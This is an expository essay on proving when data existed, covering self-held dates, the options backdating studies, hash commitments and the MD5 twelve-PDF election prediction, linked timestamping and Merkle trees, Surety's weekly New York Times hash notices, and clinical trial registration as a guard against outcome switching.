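# Timestamped external evidence and commitments outside a generator's control

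## What a timestamp proves and why the maker of a claim cannot supply it

A timestamp is a record that ties a piece of data to a point in time. Examples include the postmark on a letter and a notary's dated stamp on a contract. To make a digital timestamp, someone usually computes a short string of characters from a file and sends it to another party, who records when it arrived. Timestamps matter in disputes that depend on the order of events, such as which of two inventors had an idea first or whether a forecaster named the winner before the vote.

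Most dates people encounter are weaker than this. A file's "last modified" date comes from the clock of the computer that holds it, and the owner can set that clock. A software project's version history takes its dates from the programmers' own machines, and ordinary tools can rewrite them. A company's log sits on the company's own servers. When someone asks an AI system what it did an hour ago, the system composes its answer at the time of the question. In each case the date comes from the generator, meaning the person, organisation or AI system whose claim is in doubt.

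Before computers, people used paper records to partly solve this problem. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes the inventor's laboratory notebook, with numbered, sewn-in pages and no blanks, which a notary or a manager signs at intervals. It also mentions the letter that an inventor posts to himself and leaves unopened. These methods assume that tampering leaves traces and that the document has passed through a second party whose honesty or neutrality other people accept. Digital files undermine the first assumption, since anyone can change a bit on a disk without marking the disk, so the proof has to depend on the second party alone.

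### The case against self-held records

An outsider who examines a dated record cannot see when it was written. The generator may have written it on that date, or written it later, knowing how things had turned out, and backdated it. If the generator could easily have produced the same record by backdating, the outsider should expect to see it in either case, so seeing it gives no reason to believe one history over the other. Even a generator that really did write the file in March therefore has no evidence that a forger could not also produce.

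Probability theory puts this in one line. Write the odds that the claim is honest as the chance that it is honest divided by the chance that it is invented. Then

odds after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | honest) / P(record | invented)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a man says in November that back in March he predicted an October court ruling, and his listeners think there is a 20% chance he is telling the truth, or odds of 1 to 4. He produces a file dated March. An honest forecaster would have such a file with a probability of, say, 0.95, and a fabricator would have made one with a probability of 0.90. The ratio is 1.06, which raises the chance that he is honest from 20% to about 21%. Suppose instead that he produces a notice in a March newspaper that fixes the text of the prediction. Perhaps only half of honest forecasters would have published one, but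 a fabricator could have one only by corrupting the newspaper's archives or breaking the cryptography, and 0.001 is a generous estimate of that probability. The ratio is 500, so the odds become 125 to 1 and the chance that he is honest rises above 99%.

The figures are made up, but the structure does not depend on them. The result depends mostly on the denominator, the probability that a fabricator would hold the same record. Making the file longer, or adding drafts and second thoughts, strengthens the evidence only to the extent that those things are hard to add afterwards. The same calculation applies to a missing notice. If half of honest forecasters never place one, its absence lowers the probability of honesty from 20% to about 11%, which is only suggestive. Its absence would be much stronger evidence where everyone routinely timestamps.

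Executive stock options provide evidence that people backdate records when they control the date. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares at a fixed price, normally the market price on the day of the grant. A company that chooses the grant date afterwards can pick a day when the shares were cheap, giving the executive a hidden discount. Until August 2002, American executives reported such grants on a form due 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. From August 29, 2002, they had two business days to report them to the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Heron and Lie used this change to test for backdating in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* Before the change, share prices had tended to fall just before the stated grant dates and rise just after them. Under the new rule,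 this pattern was much weaker. It vanished for grants reported within one day and tended to grow with the delay in reporting.

A second paper, *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated* (Heron and Lie, 2009), used this pattern to estimate the fraction of grants that were manipulated. If nobody manipulates dates, the share return in the month after a grant should be lower than the return in the month before it about half the time. If a fraction q of grants show that lower return, the manipulated fraction is roughly 1 − 2q, assuming every manipulated grant shows a higher return afterwards. For unscheduled grants priced at the market, the estimate was 23.0% before the rule and 10.0% after it. Under the new rule, it was 7.0% for grants filed on time and 19.9% for grants filed late. For grants filed within a single day, it was 0.3%.

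The gap between 7.0% and 19.9% does not measure the effect of a deadline alone, because late filers chose to be late, some of them presumably because they were backdating. The fall from 23.0% to 10.0% does not have this problem, but it followed the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, when investors were watching executives more closely. That scrutiny would not explain why the price pattern depended on the number of days between grant and report. This last result bears most directly on self-held dates, because the company could manipulate the date only while it alone held it.

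### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A cleverer procedure alone would not let the generator date its own files, for a general reason given by Haber and Stornetta. For any algorithm A that computes a certificate c = A(x, τ) from a document x and timing information τ, a forger can run A later with the same τ and get the same c, unless something else constrains the process. Adding randomness to A does not prevent this. Cryptography therefore cannot create a date by itself, but three cryptographic tools let a very small deposit with an outsider stand in for a large and secret document.

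A hash function h turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. Its most important property is collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different files x and x′ with h(x) = h(x′). In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) infer that a hash must come later than its document, since nobody can feasibly construct a document to fit an existing hash. Proving that a hash existed on a certain day therefore proves that the document existed by then, even if the witness who received the hash never saw the document.

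A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anyone can check with a matching public key. It ties the message to the key but doesn't prove when the message was signed, because the holder can sign a page today and put an earlier date on it. Signatures become useful for dating when a different party signs. A timestamp authority receives a hash, adds the time, signs the two together and returns the result as a certificate. Its customers must still trust it not to sign a false time to help someone. Haber and Stornetta set out to remove this weakness by chaining the certificates together.

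The third tool is the commitment. Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, compare it to a locked box. The sender puts a message in the box and hands it over, then later hands over the key. A useful commitment has two properties, and Silde (2025) gives their usual modern definitions in *Commitments and Zero-Knowledge*. A commitment is binding if it is hard to find two valid openings that contain different messages, and hiding if it is hard to tell a commitment to a given message from a random value of the same form.

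The obvious way to commit to a message m is to publish h(m). This is binding, but for many messages it hides nothing. If the message is the name of the winner in a race between two candidates, a reader can hash both names and see which result matches. Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a larger example in a 2012 post for the FTC. There are about a billion possible Social Security numbers, and a laptop could hash all of them in less time than it takes to get a coffee. Anyone who saved the results in an index could then look up any hash immediately. By 2024, FTC staff estimated that the same search would take seconds. The attacker guesses messages and checks their hashes rather than reversing the function, so how well a hash hides a message depends on how hard the message is to guess.

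The remedy is to mix in a random value r and publish

c = H(r, m)

where H is a hash function. To open the commitment the generator releases r and m, and anyone can recompute c. If r is 128 random bits, a reader who wants to test even a single guess at m must try up to 2^128 values of r, which is out of reach.

People call this step salting, which has caused confusion. A password salt is normally stored openly beside the hash and only prevents an attacker from preparing an index in advance, whereas r must stay secret until the commitment is opened. In the discussion under Felten's post, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky pointed out that an attacker who has the salt can still try all billion Social Security numbers, and Felten agreed that he should have chosen another word.

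Binding follows from the collision resistance of H, since two openings of the same c would be a collision, but hiding does not. If we attach the first bit of m to the output of a collision-resistant function, the new function is just as collision-resistant but reveals that bit. Halevi and Micali make this objection to the simple construction. The usual reply is to assume more about H. The Stanford lecture notes *Commitments and the Random Oracle Model* treat it as a random function, so that the output looks random to anyone who lacks r, though they acknowledge that no real hash function is a random function. Halevi and Micali avoided this assumption. In their basic scheme, the sender hashes a random string x instead of the message and publishes the hash with a simple function, drawn at random from those that map x to m. This let them prove hiding while assuming only that H is collision-resistant.

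The two properties cannot both be absolute. Zhandry and Zhang (2021) explain in *Notes for Lecture 10* that if a commitment revealed nothing even to a reader with unlimited computing power, it would have to be compatible with every message, so a sender with unlimited computing power could open it to any of them. In hash-based commitments, binding is the property that depends on limited computing power. H maps infinitely many inputs to outputs of a fixed length, so collisions exist, and the scheme is safe as long as nobody can find them.

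Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, showed that a genuine timestamp on a hash does not prove what its maker knew if the maker can give several files the same hash. On November 30, 2007, they published a single hash and claimed that it committed them to a correct prediction of the election a year later. They had used MD5, a function for which other researchers had found collisions in 2004. On the same page, they explained the trick. They had prepared twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner, and inserted computed blocks of data into a hidden image in each file until all twelve had the same MD5 hash. This took eleven collisions, each requiring no more than two days on a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary computer. Someone who received one of the files could not tell from it that the other eleven existed.

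A generator might publish an encrypted file and promise to release the key later. The Stanford notes list this among the things that are not commitments, because a different key decrypts the same ciphertext to a different message. That second message would be gibberish if the original were a page of English prose, but it might look just as plausible if the original were a bare number.

### Before and after

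A deposited hash shows only that the data existed before a certain time, which is called proof of priority. Showing that data came into being after a certain time requires proof of posteriority. Bayer and colleagues give a rule for each. To show that a document is older than some moment, its maker must cause an event that depends on the document and that others can observe. To show that it is younger, the maker must include in it a report of something that nobody could have predicted. Kidnappers use the second rule when they photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper.

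The forum post *Proof of posteriority* illustrates the pair with a rented car. The customer expects the rental company to charge him for dents he did not make, so he films the car and its existing damage before he drives off. The company could say that he shot the film at the end of the rental, after denting the car himself, so he immediately puts a hash of the video into a transaction on Bitcoin, the digital currency whose public ledger grows by a new block roughly every ten minutes. This proves that the film existed before he left. When he returns the car, he worries that the company will blame him for damage that somebody does later. He films the undamaged bodywork, but this time the company could say that he shot the film on the first day. He therefore writes the hash of the newest Bitcoin block on a sheet of paper and keeps it in view throughout the film, since nobody could have known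 that value on the first day.

A generator can show that data was created between two dates by including material from the public record in the data, as in the second film, and then adding the data to the public record, as in the first. As one reader pointed out under the post, the ledger is an external witness that people have to trust. That trust is spread over many parties, though, and no single one of them can easily rewrite the ledger.

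The proof of priority is stronger because it covers every bit of the file, since changing one bit changes the hash, while the proof of posteriority covers only the content that depended on the unpredictable value. If someone pastes today's block hash at the end of an old essay, the file is new but the essay is still old. The sheet of paper has the same weakness now that software can insert writing into finished footage, and this is hard to fix for video. Haber and Stornetta noticed more generally that if time can pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp is evidence only that nobody has back-dated the document. They made an exception for records that are stamped as part of being created. For example, a telephone switch could require each call to carry data from the previous call and pass data on to the next.

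### Four conditions

A dated commitment supports a claim like "we knew this beforehand" or "we have not changed this since" only if four conditions hold.

1. The generator makes the commitment before anyone knows the outcome.
2. The commitment is binding, so that it can open to one message only.
3. An external witness holds it, in a place where the generator can neither alter nor delete it.
4. Outsiders know how many commitments the generator made.

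The "outcome" in the first condition can be the discovery of which documents matter, as well as an event such as an election. Haber and Stornetta describe a firm that stamps all its documents on the day it creates them. Years later a few turn out to be incriminating, but it is too late to doctor them, because when they were stamped nobody knew which ones would matter or what changes would help. Haber and Stornetta call such documents tamper-unpredictable. This is also the best case for ordinary business logs, provided that a hash of the log is sent outside the company every evening.

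The PlayStation forecast failed only the second condition. The option grants failed the third until the company reported them, and the two-day rule worked because it brought in a witness sooner. Deletion matters as much as alteration, because a forecaster who posts predictions on a page he controls can delete the wrong ones and leave the right one unaltered.

The fourth condition is the easiest to overlook, because each commitment looks perfect when examined by itself. Stevens and his colleagues could have appeared to predict the winner without breaking a hash function, by publishing twelve sound commitments, one for each candidate, under twelve different names and opening only the one for the winner. No cryptographic check of the opened commitment will detect this selective disclosure, because detecting it requires an outsider to know about the other eleven.

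Even a timestamp that meets all four conditions only dates the data. A false statement can have a valid timestamp. The timestamp does not identify an author either, since anyone who obtains a copy of a file can hash it, and a thief who stamps a stolen design before its designer does will have the earlier date. A signature inside the stamped file identifies only whoever held a certain key, and that person may also have copied the work. The timestamp also does not show how the data were produced, since a researcher can invent measurements and stamp them the same day. Option grants are again an example. In what Heron and Lie call springloading, a company grants options shortly before a price rise that it expects, and it can report such a grant on time with the correct date.

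## Linked timestamps and the hash printed in The New York Times

Haber and Stornetta began their 1991 paper with the simplest external witness, a company that keeps copies. They called this a digital safety-deposit box and then fixed its faults one by one. A client sends a document to a timestamping service, which records the date and time of arrival and stores a copy. If anyone later challenges the document, the client compares it with the stored copy, and a match shows that nobody has changed it since the recorded date.

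The box has four faults. An eavesdropper can read the document on its way to the service, and the service itself can read it for as long as it holds the copy. Long documents cost a lot to send and store. The service may garble a copy, stamp it with the wrong time or lose it, and any of these accidents ruins the client's proof. Worst of all, nothing stops the service from recording a false date as a favour to a client.

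A timestamp authority avoids the first three problems by signing a hash and a time instead of storing the file. The client checks the signature at once to confirm that the hash arrived intact and that the time is right. She keeps the certificate herself, so the service has no archive to lose.

Collusion is still possible. In an interview posted as *Genesis of Blockchain*, Haber recalled that a company was already selling signed timestamps, along with a multi-million-dollar atomic clock. An accurate clock doesn't stop the signer from lying about the time. Haber and Stornetta disliked having to trust the signer, but they had so much trouble finding an alternative that they tried to prove there was none. Today's standard for signed timestamps still relies on the signer's honesty.

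### Linking each certificate to the one before

Their first remedy uses the fact that nobody can know in advance which requests a service will receive. If every certificate must contain data from the previous request, the service cannot prepare certificates early or slip extra ones in later. The client who makes the nth request receives a signed certificate

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ; Lₙ)

in which tₙ is the time, IDₙ is the client's number and yₙ is the hash of her document. The linking information Lₙ comes from the previous certificate:

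Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

The last term is a hash of the previous linking information, which contains a hash of the linking information before it, and so on back to the first request. This structure is a hash chain. Once the next request arrives, the service also tells the client that requester's identity.

Suppose Alice holds certificate 500 and Bob suspects that she and the service made it up. Bob asks client 501 for its certificate, which should contain Alice's hash in its linking information. If he suspects client 501 too, he can go on to client 502, or work backwards from 499.

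The service cannot put a later date on Alice's document, because the certificate would need data from requests that have not arrived. It also cannot put an earlier date on it, because other people already hold the certificates that followed that date, and those certificates do not contain her hash. Fitting her document into the existing chain would require a hash collision. Haber and Stornetta point out that these constraints do not depend on signatures.

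The service can still cheat by inventing a run of certificates around the false one, long enough that Bob gives up before he reaches an honest client. The scheme also requires clients to keep their certificates for years. To ease this burden, a second version links each certificate to the previous k certificates instead of one, so Bob can ask any of the next k clients, and a forger needs simultaneous collisions for k documents. Neither version works well for a service with few customers, because the chain places a document only between the requests before and after it, which could be days apart.

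### Letting the hash choose the witnesses

The second remedy needs no central company. It uses a pseudorandom generator G, an algorithm that stretches a short input into a long output that nobody can feasibly distinguish from random numbers. The client feeds in her hash y and reads the output as a list of k other clients:

G(y) = (ID₁, ID₂, …, IDₖ)

She sends the hash y to all of them, and each returns a signed statement of y and the time. These k signed statements are her timestamp. Anyone can run G on y to confirm that she asked the right people.

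A forger would need k accomplices and cannot choose them. If a fraction ε of all clients would lie for him, a random list consists entirely of liars with probability ε^k, so he must expect to try about ε^−k different hashes. When one client in ten is corrupt, twenty witnesses mean about 10^20 attempts. About the same protection requires 67 witnesses when half the clients are corrupt, and about 440 when nine in ten are. Haber and Stornetta add that the forger must also find a plausible document for the hash that works, though this is easy if he can get a new hash by changing the spacing.

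The calculation assumes that he cannot register thousands of clients under false names, which would let him raise ε as far as he liked. The scheme also requires many strangers to answer promptly. The paper suggests accepting replies from only some of the k witnesses and choosing a larger k to compensate. But the timestamp is complete as soon as the replies arrive, and nobody has to track down other clients when a dispute starts.

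### Hash trees

A long chain is slow to check. If a challenger trusts only one certificate in every N, he may have to follow up to N links to reach one he trusts. Bayer and colleagues reduced this to about log₂ N by arranging the hashes in a tree. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle had earlier used such trees, now called Merkle trees, to authenticate a directory of encryption keys.

The service collects requests for a fixed period, called a round. Suppose that eight documents arrive, with hashes h₁ to h₈. The service joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four values:

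p₁ = H(h₁, h₂), p₂ = H(h₃, h₄), p₃ = H(h₅, h₆), p₄ = H(h₇, h₈)

It then does the same with those four, and finally with the two that result:

q₁ = H(p₁, p₂), q₂ = H(p₃, p₄)

R = H(q₁, q₂)

The single value R is the root, and the service publishes it.

The owner of document 3 keeps her document and three hashes, h₄, p₁ and q₂, with a note of whether each goes on the left or the right. To prove that her document was in the round, she hashes it to get h₃ and then computes

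H(h₃, h₄) = p₂, H(p₁, p₂) = q₁, H(q₁, q₂) = R

If the result matches the published root R, the document existed before R appeared. She can check this with the three hashes, which are called an inclusion proof, without the other seven documents or any help from the service. Anyone adding a ninth document afterwards would have to find hashes that lead from it to the same R, which again requires a collision.

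Doubling the number of documents adds one layer to the tree and one hash to each proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a round of a million documents needs proofs of twenty hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. The service still has only one value to publish, so it can publish it somewhere prominent. Bayer and colleagues suggested a daily newspaper advertisement, which libraries in many places would preserve on microfilm.

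They thought the older schemes were still useful alongside trees. A chain records the exact sequence of entries, which matters in a laboratory notebook. Randomly chosen witnesses leave signatures, whereas a tree does not guarantee a minimum number of witnesses or that any of them will keep records. They therefore described a possible combination in which a company chains its own accounts and sends the latest value to a shared service. The service builds a tree from many companies' values, and randomly chosen witnesses sign the root.

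### Renewing an old timestamp

A broken hash function harms timestamps more than payments. As Haber and Stornetta observe, money transferred before the break stays transferred, but every timestamp that relied on the function comes into doubt. They hoped that having to produce a meaningful document would slow forgers down, since only a tiny fraction of possible strings are readable English. This requirement gives little protection in a format with room for hidden data, as the PlayStation forecast later showed with its twelve PDF files, which looked ordinary on the page.

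A better defence is to stamp the document again before the old hash function fails. The owner submits the document and its old certificate together to a new service that uses a stronger hash function. When the old function later breaks, the new certificate shows that the pair already existed when nobody could have forged the old certificate, so the original date remains valid.

The owner has to stamp the document D and its certificate C together. The 1991 paper proposed renewing the certificate alone, a mistake that Bayer and colleagues corrected. C refers to D only through its old hash, so if someone learns to make a second document D′ with that hash, C fits both, and a new stamp on C alone does not show which is the original. A new stamp on the pair does, because it applies the stronger hash function to D itself.

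Services that never see their clients' files cannot carry out the renewal alone, because someone who has the file D must hash it again. An owner who loses interest or misses the warning will end up with a certificate that proves much less.

Timestamps can also protect signatures. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta recommend stamping a signed document together with its signature as soon as the signer has finished. If mathematicians later learn to break signatures with keys of that length, the stamp shows that this signature was made before they could. Renewing timestamps works indefinitely, provided the people who run the service keep up with research on hash functions.

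### Surety's weekly notice

Haber and Stornetta worked at Bellcore, the research laboratory of the American regional telephone companies. Bellcore spun off their invention as a company called Surety, which began selling timestamps in early 1995 and whose product is called AbsoluteProof. According to Surety's *Our Technology*, software on the customer's network computes the hash and sends only that to Surety. Surety combines the hashes that arrive at the same moment into a Merkle tree, links the result into a chain and returns a certificate called a seal. Once a week it publishes a summary value in The New York Times.

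*The little-known history of blockchain, as told by its inventors*, an interview published by BSV Blockchain, a group that promotes a digital currency, explains how Surety produces the printed value. At the end of the week, Surety builds another Merkle tree from that week's sequence of hashes and publishes the root in an advertisement in the Sunday edition. Because the hashes are chained, the printed value also depends on earlier weeks. Haber told an audience that every bit of it depends on every bit of every request since 1995, according to NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*.

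Surety has also had to replace its hash functions. Haber says in *Genesis of Blockchain* that the system originally used both MD5 and SHA-1, so that a weakness in one would not break it. He dates this to 1991, but the US government did not publish SHA-1 until 1995, so he is probably describing the commercial service. Researchers found collisions in both MD5 and SHA-1. By his account, Surety switched to SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160 when weaknesses in MD5 became known.

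A company that controls the whole chain can recompute it from any point, and the new version will be just as consistent as the old one. Bob can detect this only if he finds an honest customer who kept a certificate. Once a root has appeared in the newspaper, he can instead check the seal against a printed copy. The legal blog Letters Blogatory compares the printed hash with one posted on a website. A forger could supply a false file and hack the site to show a matching hash, the blog argues, but would find it much harder to alter a newspaper held in libraries everywhere. It adds that this protects only a person who is willing to go to the library.

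Printing the hash also lets a customer check a document with just its seal and the corresponding newspaper value, so the proof still works if Surety and its database no longer exist.

The protection is weaker over short periods. If a customer asked Surety in November for a seal dated March, Surety would have to connect the document to a root that readers have had since March, which it cannot feasibly do. If the customer asked on Friday for a seal dated Tuesday of the same week, the root covering Tuesday would not be printed until Sunday, so only the certificates that other customers received between Tuesday and Friday could expose the fraud. Surety claims that its published values make backdating impossible for anyone, including itself, but the newspaper alone supports that claim only for dates before the most recent printed root.

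The notice also does not show how many seals a customer has bought, so it does not prevent selective disclosure. As a partial solution, the 1991 paper suggests that businesses stamp a daily log of all their document hashes. A reader who has the log can then tell whether a document is missing, but only if the company logged every document.

### Whether the notices continue

The notices are older than the company. Haber says that he and Stornetta found one from 1991, when the first version of the software was running at Bellcore. The inventors reissued twelve consecutive notices as digital collectibles, and the date of the first also supports an early start. *World's First Blockchain Creators Celebrate History with NFT Mints on Kadena* (Lorepunk, 2023) reports that it marked the week when President George H. W. Bush fainted at a state dinner in Japan, which was in January 1992.

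It is less clear whether Surety still prints them. Its website describes the weekly notice in the present tense but gives no date. The best independent evidence is from July 2018, when the Letters Blogatory blogger came across the notice in his Sunday paper and photographed it. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has photographs, also from 2018, of Haber with the then-current hash circled in red. Haber was still showing the notice to audiences in October 2019.

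After that, the evidence comes from the inventors and their business partners. According to the 2021 interview with BSV Blockchain, the hashes were still appearing in the Times. A press release for the thirtieth anniversary, *Early Blockchain Inventors Celebrate 30 Years Since Inception*, calls the chain the world's oldest in continuous operation. In November 2023 Lorepunk found Surety still advertising its product, but Surety could have been selling seals without buying newspaper space. The notices therefore probably ran until at least 2021, and whether they still appear in 2026 is unconfirmed. A reader could find out by checking a recent Sunday paper. Old seals are safe either way, because libraries keep the printed pages. A seal issued after the last notice would depend on Surety's own records and any certificates its other customers had kept.

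Few people bought the service. Haber told BSV Blockchain that no competitor had beaten Surety, and that businesses were content to rely on the dates of their files and deal with discrepancies when they arose. The founders' first investor refused to have his own company's records sealed when he learned that it would mean connecting the company's computers to the Internet. Bitcoin later made the idea famous. It borrowed the chain of hashes and replaced the newspaper with a public competition among computers.

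### Order without clock time

Letters Blogatory also objects that a newspaper notice cannot show that the clock on Surety's computer was right. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* in effect replies that the time comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the official US timekeeper. That guards against a faulty clock, but outsiders still have only Surety's word that it recorded the time it received.

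In *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes* (1998), Buldas, Laud and colleagues examined what a timestamp can prove without trust in the service that issued it. They raised two objections to plain signed certificates. If the service's secret key leaks, a thief can sign stamps for any past date, which makes genuine old stamps unreliable too. Even if the key never leaks, nobody can check that the service signed at the time it states. Users must therefore trust the service unconditionally, and they concluded that a secure system cannot rely on secret keys alone.

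Their more modest goal was to let anyone with two stamps prove which came first. A chain already allows this, because a later stamp depends on the earlier one through a series of hashes, so no one could have computed the later one without the earlier one. But a verifier may have to recompute every stamp between them. A tree is quicker to verify but does not prove the order of documents within a round, where the service can arrange them as it likes. The Digital Notary system limited this problem by using one-second rounds, but such short rounds are inefficient when few documents arrive.

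Buldas and colleagues instead link each stamp to two earlier ones, the stamp immediately before it and one further back that serves as a shortcut. In their numbering, stamp 10 links to stamps 9 and 7, so the path back to stamp 4 runs through 7, 6 and 5 and skips 8 and 9. For any two stamps numbered below 2^k, where k is more than 2, the shortest path has at most 3k − 5 links, which means at most 55 links among the first million stamps.

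The service publishes a value for each round in a newspaper, as Surety does. Clients should check their stamps promptly, while the service's signature can still be used in court as evidence against the service. The service can defend itself against a forged stamp by producing every stamp from that round, showing that the disputed one is not among them, and recomputing the value it published.

This establishes the order in which people obtained their stamps, which may differ from the order in which they wrote the documents. The time the service writes on a stamp also remains unproven.

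A verifier can tie stamps to clock time by stamping random numbers of her own, called nonces. If she submits one at nine o'clock and another at ten, any stamp between them in the chain must date from that hour. The same method can bound the time of a signature. The signer stamps a nonce, includes that stamp in the document, signs the document and then stamps the signature, which must have been made between the two stamps.

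The verifier's nonces convince only the verifier, because other people have no reason to believe her account of when she sent them. A value printed in a Sunday newspaper can convince everyone, since nobody disputes the paper's date, but it can date a stamp only to within a week.

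## Clinical trial registration

A clinical trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a medical experiment before they carry it out. Registration works as a commitment without cryptography. Researchers submit the plan itself rather than a hash, and an outside body dates it, publishes it, and keeps the old text if the researchers later change it. The US National Library of Medicine runs the best-known registry, ClinicalTrials.gov.

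### Why the number of outcomes matters

A trial compares treated patients with a control group on one or more outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks or blood pressure. Any two groups differ a little by chance. Researchers therefore call a difference significant at the 5% level only if a useless treatment would produce one at least that large at most 5% of the time.

Suppose that researchers test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes. Each has a 0.95 probability of showing nothing, so the chance that at least one looks significant is

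1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

About half of these flukes would make the drug look harmful. The chance of at least one in the drug's favour is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. Outcomes in a real trial are seldom independent. For example, a patient who has a heart attack is also more likely to die. This correlation usually lowers both figures, but they can still be far above the 5% a reader would assume.

If the researchers publish only the outcome that worked, their paper looks the same as one from a team that measured nothing else, but it is much weaker evidence. Suppose a trial tests a single outcome named beforehand, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. A significant result is then 16 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. If the researchers instead pick the best of 20 outcomes, they are almost certain to find a significant result when the drug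 works on all of them and have a 64% chance when it works on none, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. To tell these cases apart, a reader must know how many outcomes the researchers planned to measure and which one they had chosen as the main test, called the primary outcome.

A company can do the same thing with whole trials. If it runs 20 trials of a useless drug, it should expect about one significant result, and it can publish only that one.

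### The journal editors' rule

Journal editors could demand disclosure because researchers need to publish. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members included the editors of The Lancet and The New England Journal of Medicine, announced a registration requirement for its 11 member journals in *Clinical Trial Registration*. The journals would consider a trial that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005 only if the researchers had registered it by the time enrolment began. Researchers with older trials had until September 13, 2005 to register them. The registry had to be free to read, open to anyone who wanted to register a trial, and run by a non-profit organisation. At the time, the editors knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov.

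Registration had until then been largely voluntary, so the rule made a missing entry suspicious for the first time.

The following May, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Update on Trials Registration*, listed 20 items that an entry must contain. These include the treatment and its duration, the criteria for admitting patients, the target number of patients, the funding source, the primary outcome and the key secondary outcomes. Researchers must state when they will measure each outcome, for example "blood pressure at 12 months". The registry assigns the trial's number and the registration date, so the researchers cannot choose either.

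A registry entry is binding in the sense that the old text stays on display, but nothing in it is secret. Drug companies could object that competitors would read their plans, and the editors replied that greater public confidence outweighed this drawback. A sealed plan would date the choice of outcomes equally well, but it would not tell patients which trials they could join or stop researchers from duplicating each other's work, as registration is also supposed to do. ClinicalTrials.gov has a "lock box" that keeps the details of medical device trials private until the device wins approval. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, the current version of the rule, rejects lock-box entries.

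Researchers can edit an entry at any time, and may have good reason to, for instance if patients enrol too slowly or a measuring device proves unreliable. According to *How to Read a Study Record*, the guide to ClinicalTrials.gov, earlier versions remain available through a link to the record's history. The World Health Organization (WHO) requires registries to offer a public audit trail of any changes, in a standard quoted by TranspariMED (2018).

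Readers have to trust the library to preserve that trail, because there is no hash printed in a newspaper that would expose a change. But the library has no stake in whether a given drug works, and other people hold copies. In April 2022, Holst and Carlisle downloaded 147,377 past versions of the records of 11,908 trials for *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered* (2024). If someone at the library rewrote one of those versions now, it would no longer match the downloaded copy.

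### Heart trials before and after 2000

Evidence that registration changes results comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It covers the large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

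Twelve of the later 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Kaplan and Irvin argue that if the researchers had been free to make those their main outcomes, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

Many other things changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim. They could discount tougher comparisons for new drugs, because the share of trials with a placebo group barely changed, from 60% to 64%. They could also discount industry support, which was common in the later trials but would be expected to push results toward finding a benefit. They found it harder to dismiss the improvement in ordinary heart care, which leaves a new treatment less to add. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

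Their list of trials suggests another confounder, the choice of primary outcome. By a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only 4 of the 25 later ones had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug can often change more easily than it can prevent deaths. This cannot be the whole explanation, because among trials whose primary outcome was death, stroke or a similar event, about 7 of 14 found a benefit in the earlier period and 1 of 21 in the later one.

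The timing of the registrations is a more serious problem. Twelve of the later trials first received funding before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov. Most of those teams probably enrolled patients before they could register. Registering late could still have committed them to an outcome before they saw the results, but the comparison doesn't test the editors' rule, which requires registration before enrolment.

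Losing the freedom to choose outcomes therefore probably caused some of the drop in the success rate, but nobody can say how much. For comparison, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

### Comparing the papers with the plans

Registration can prevent researchers from switching outcomes only if they expect someone to notice. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether anyone would notice. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015, and looked for a protocol (the full written plan) dated before each trial began. If they found none, they used the last registry entry from before the start. They then searched each paper for every planned outcome and any added ones.

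The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes, or 5.4 per trial, that the researchers had not declared as new. The CONSORT reporting guidelines, which all five journals were listed as endorsing, allow researchers to change an outcome if they say so and explain why. The team counted any declared change as correct.

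The team found at least one undeclared discrepancy in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journal a letter about each of those trials. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected every letter. The Lancet printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days, and the BMJ and Annals of Internal Medicine posted online every letter they received.

In their replies, some editors treated the comparison as largely someone else's job. JAMA's editors wrote that inaccurate entries were more a matter for the people who oversee the registries. The New England Journal's editors said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol. Goldacre and colleagues had spent between one and seven hours per trial making that comparison.

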